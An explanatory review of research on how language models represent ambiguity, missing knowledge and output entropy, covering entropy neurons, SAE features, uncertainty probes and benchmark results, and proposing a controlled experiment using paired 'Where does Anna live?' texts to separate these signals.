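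Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two meanings of "football", association and American, and none to any others. Suppose it also splits its probability between 1804 and 1806 for the birth year of the French composer Louise Farrenc.

| Question | Possible answers | H(Y given x) | I(Y; Z given x) | H(Y given x, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is a football? | round; oval | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
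| When was Louise Farrenc born? | 1804; 1806 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| How many players does a football team have on the field? | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that tracks interpretive uncertainty should respond to the question about the ball but not the one about Farrenc, while a unit that tracks output entropy should respond equally to both.

The question about players also has two readings, but the answer is 11 in both sports. A unit that detects multiple readings should respond to it, whereas one that detects only ambiguities that affect the answer should not. The difference between the two quantities follows from another way to write the mutual information:

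I(Y; Z | x) = H(Z | x) − H(Z | x, Y)

Here H(Z | x) is the uncertainty about the reading, and H(Z | x, Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the answer. The answer "round" identifies the sport, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the 1 bit of interpretive uncertainty. The answer "11" gives no information about the sport, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Nahum and colleagues prove that the mutual information equals the interpretive uncertainty when each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer. They point out that an ambiguity with no effect on the immediate answer can still matter later, for example if the user then asks how long a match lasts.

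Many papers on uncertainty use the same algebra with the model's parameters, θ, in place of the reading. Liang and colleagues explain that I(Y; θ | x) then measures epistemic uncertainty, because it is large when plausible parameter settings would give different answers. "Mutual information" can therefore refer to a measure of ambiguity in one paper and of epistemic uncertainty in another.

Researchers often estimate the ambiguity term by having a model write several clarifications of a question and then answer each one. Nahum and colleagues show that gaps in a model's knowledge can distort this estimate in both directions. A model with information about only one championship may give the same winner under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing. Suppose it gives 1804 a probability of 0.9 after one wording of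 the Farrenc question and 0.1 after another, with the rest going to one other year. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit, while the entropy for each wording is 0.47 bits. The method would attribute the remaining 0.53 bits to ambiguity, although the question has only one reading.

Their alternative ignores the answers, groups clarifications with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.633 across three datasets, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method. The two methods performed almost equally on AmbigQA. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instead divides the aleatoric estimate among parts of the input. The total estimates were higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones on both AmbigQA and AmbiEnt.

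### Neurons and features that control output entropy

Entropy neurons change how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are while barely changing which token is most likely. They are MLP neurons in the last layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found residual-stream coordinates for question ambiguity. Earlier researchers had noticed that some last-layer neurons have very large output weights but almost no direct effect on next-token scores. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that served no purpose.

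Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out what entropy neurons do in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). A model normalises the final residual-stream vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for each possible next token. A few directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores. In GPT-2 Small, they make up about a dozen of the 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This increases the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector and therefore all the scores.

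For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. If an entropy neuron halves the scores to 1 and 0, the same token is still the most likely, but the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, first letting the divisor change and then holding it constant. Holding it constant removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen ones. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. When a model repeated a passage from earlier in the text, these neurons raised the entropy of its predictions, which limits the penalty for a confident wrong prediction.

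Similar signals appear among sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Some features are dense, meaning they activate on more than a tenth of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were by-products of training the SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the dense features from a Gemma 2 model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense features, so the original ones probably reflected something in the model.

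In one late-layer SAE, only 0.4% of the features were substantially aligned with the directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, but these features made up 40% of the SAE's dense features. One pair of them points in nearly opposite directions, and the pair's combined activation correlated strongly with output entropy. Ablating the pair's direction changed the entropy, but much less with the normalisation held constant. Other features in the same group had a negligible effect, so lying in these directions isn't enough to make a feature an entropy signal.

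Neither result shows that the model represents ambiguity. An entropy neuron flattens the output whatever the reason, and a model can respond to an ambiguous question without one by giving "round" and "oval" equal scores directly. Next-token entropy also differs from uncertainty about the answer. If every answer begins "A football is", entropy may be low for those words even though the model could continue with either "round" or "oval".

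### Signals of doubt about an answer

Semantic entropy comes closer to H(Y | x). The method samples several answers, groups those that entail each other, and computes the entropy over the groups, so that "Round" and "It's round" count as one answer. Because sampling is slow, Jannik Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states. But if the model samples each question's two answers equally often, the football and Farrenc questions both have 1 bit of semantic entropy, so even a perfect probe would give them the same score.

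Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) used probes to distinguish knowable from unknowable next words. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the probes were linear, predicted confidence about individual tokens, and worked best on the middle layers. The distinction between knowable and unknowable words is closer to the one between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It doesn't isolate ambiguity, because the next word can be unknowable even in a text with only one reading, such as "My lucky number is".

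More recent work has found a signal about an answer's correctness that appears after the model has given the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They trained a probe on the residual stream at the line break straight after the answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether the model would detect its error with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's outputs. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, patching in the activations from the line break restored error detection, which suggests that the model uses this signal.

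A confidence signal reflects how well an answer fits the question, so it may be high even when the question is ambiguous. "Round" is a correct answer to "What shape is a football?" if "football" means soccer, and a model could be confident in it even though the user may have meant American football.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tried to assign separate directions to different causes of doubt: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they chose words that express doubt or certainty and calculated which residual-stream directions tend to promote those words in the output. They then subtracted the average direction for certainty from the average for doubt. Finally, they adjusted the four results to make them perpendicular, so we can't learn anything about the model from the fact that the final directions are distinct.

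A preliminary test gives better evidence that models distinguish these causes of doubt. Braun and colleagues paired prompts that induced one kind of doubt, without naming it, with prompts that did not. They then checked which output words the difference in activations favoured. The ambiguity pairs favoured "ambiguous" and "ambiguity", while the incompleteness pairs favoured "cannot" and "unable". But their ambiguity category also covers vagueness and imprecision, so the difference may not be specific to text with multiple readings.

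The main test of the four directions was whether they help predict wrong answers, using a score that multiplies alignment with the directions by the average next-token entropy. Among answers of similar length, this score predicted errors better than entropy alone in all three models. In Magistral, its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.626 for entropy. The directions therefore carry information that entropy lacks, but because the score combines all four, the result doesn't show what the ambiguity direction contributes. In one published example, ambiguity is the strongest category at the word "play" in a clear statement that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness in the play. Steering along the ambiguity direction made a model less confident in part of its reasoning, but a direction for general doubt could have the same effect.

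### Whether the signals coincide

Studies of missing knowledge usually try to keep ambiguity out. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats any ambiguity left in its datasets as negligible. Goloburda and colleagues deliberately included ambiguity in their 539 triplets of questions. Each triplet contains a question with one correct answer, a question with several acceptable answers, and an ambiguous question made by removing a key detail from the first.

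One study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. For each score, it measured how much the quality of the remaining responses improved when the most uncertain ones were rejected, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is ideal rejection. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Uncertainty score | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions |
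|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse when the questions had several valid answers or included ambiguous ones, but for opposite reasons. If N answers are equally good and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, the negative log probability of any one is log N, so the score rises even though the model gives no probability to wrong answers. Ambiguous questions had lower scores than wrong answers did. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question and usually answered one interpretation with apparent confidence. If a model always answers "round" to the football question, its semantic entropy is 0, although the question has 1 bit of interpretive uncertainty.

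Output scores are therefore a poor guide to ambiguity, but the activations may still contain the missing information. Liang and colleagues point out that a model computes token probabilities from hidden states, and that answers are grouped by meaning only after that. Each step can lose information about the question but can't add any. Two hidden states can therefore produce identical probabilities even if only one of them marks the question as ambiguous.

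Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal directly in Llama 3.1 8B. On AmbigQA, a probe on a middle layer predicted whether a question was ambiguous with an AUROC of 0.73, while each of six output scores reached only 0.54 or 0.55. A trained probe has an advantage over a single number, but AUROCs this close to chance mean the output scores were nearly useless for detecting ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was only 0.56, and the output scores did about as well. A language model produced the ambiguity labels for TriviaQA, so labeling errors may have hidden a difference.

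Could the AmbigQA probe simply have detected questions that the model gets wrong? The published accuracies suggest not. Llama was wrong on 39.8% of the ambiguous questions and 36.9% of the clear ones. If a probe knew exactly which answers were wrong and nothing else, its AUROC for ambiguity would be

0.5 + (0.398 − 0.369)/2 ≈ 0.51

The probe must therefore use something other than the correctness of the answer, but this could still be the question's topic or wording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used naturally ambiguous and clear questions, which avoids the systematic differences between questions and their rewrites. However, questions about sport, for example, may be ambiguous more often than questions about chemistry. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) also used linear probes on hidden states to estimate ambiguity, in medical questions. A high score from such probes is evidence of a general ambiguity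 signal only if the clear questions cover the same topics as the ambiguous ones.

Other results suggest that signals of ambiguity and error partly overlap. Staliūnaitė and colleagues identified Qwen3 14B's wrong answers on AmbigQA more accurately when they combined semantic entropy with predicted ambiguity. The score rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on the same scale, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Using human ambiguity labels instead of the prediction raised it only to 0.471. They suggest that a continuous prediction is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the prediction may also contain information about difficulty unrelated to ambiguity.

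*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 AmbigQA questions with ambiguity labels to see if they would learn which questions a model could answer. These probes improved on a baseline in 8 of 12 settings, compared with 11 of 12 for probes trained on artificially induced gaps in the model's knowledge. Some information seems to transfer, but ambiguity labels are a poor substitute for examples of what the model doesn't know. The ambiguity directions that improved calibration in DART could similarly work in part by capturing general uncertainty.

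### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate the signals by independently varying whether a question is ambiguous and whether the model knows the answer. For example, they could always ask the model "Where does Anna live?"

| | Answer known | Answer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Anna Berg lives in Oslo and not Rome. Maria Holm lives in Lima and not Bern. | Anna Berg lives in Oslo or else Rome. Maria Holm lives in Lima or else Bern. |
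| Ambiguous | Anna Berg lives in Oslo and not Rome. Anna Holm lives in Lima and not Bern. | Anna Berg lives in Oslo or else Rome. Anna Holm lives in Lima or else Bern. |

All four texts have the same number of words. If the model weighs the possibilities equally, the different signals should have these values, in bits:

| Signal | Clear, known | Ambiguous, known | Clear, unknown | Ambiguous, unknown |
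|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing knowledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let A be 1 for an ambiguous question and U be 1 for an unknown answer. For each unit, the researchers would fit

activation = β₀ + β₁A + β₂U + β₃AU

over many such texts. A unit for interpretive uncertainty should have a large β₁ and a β₂ near zero. For missing knowledge the pattern is reversed, and for output entropy β₁ and β₂ should be about equal. A large β₃ would mean that the effect of ambiguity depends on whether the model knows the answer.

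The model may not give the possible readings equal probability. If it always puts nearly all the probability on the Anna who comes first, its output entropy will be near zero in the ambiguous, known condition. A unit that still responded in that condition would be especially informative, because it would carry information about a second reading that the output doesn't show. Researchers should therefore measure the output entropy for each text instead of assuming the values in the table.

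The texts need two further controls. A unit that detects a repeated first name would look like an ambiguity unit, but it would still respond if the question were changed to "Where does Berg live?", which is just as long and has only one reading. Similarly, a unit that detects "or else" would look like a unit for missing knowledge. Researchers could test for this by using "or else" only in the sentence about Maria. Anna's address would then be known, but the unit would still respond.

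These texts create ignorance by leaving a fact out of the prompt, which may not produce the same activations as a gap in what the model learned during training. To study such gaps, researchers could take the pairs of single-answer and ambiguous questions in the triplets from Goloburda and colleagues and sort them by whether the model answers the single-answer version correctly. They would have to match the pairs for length. A correct answer would show only that the model knows the answer for one reading of the ambiguous question.

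They should record activations at the end of the question and again after the answer, because a signal that the question has several readings could appear before the model answers, whereas the confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found depends on the answer. The same recordings would show how entropy neurons, the dense entropy features and the ambiguity direction from *U-Space* behave in each of the four conditions.

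Steering could then test how a candidate direction affects the model's output. If the direction represents interpretive uncertainty, adding it to the model's activations during a clear question should produce a reply asking which Anna the user means. If the reply were instead "I'm not sure where she lives", the direction would more likely represent missing knowledge or general doubt.
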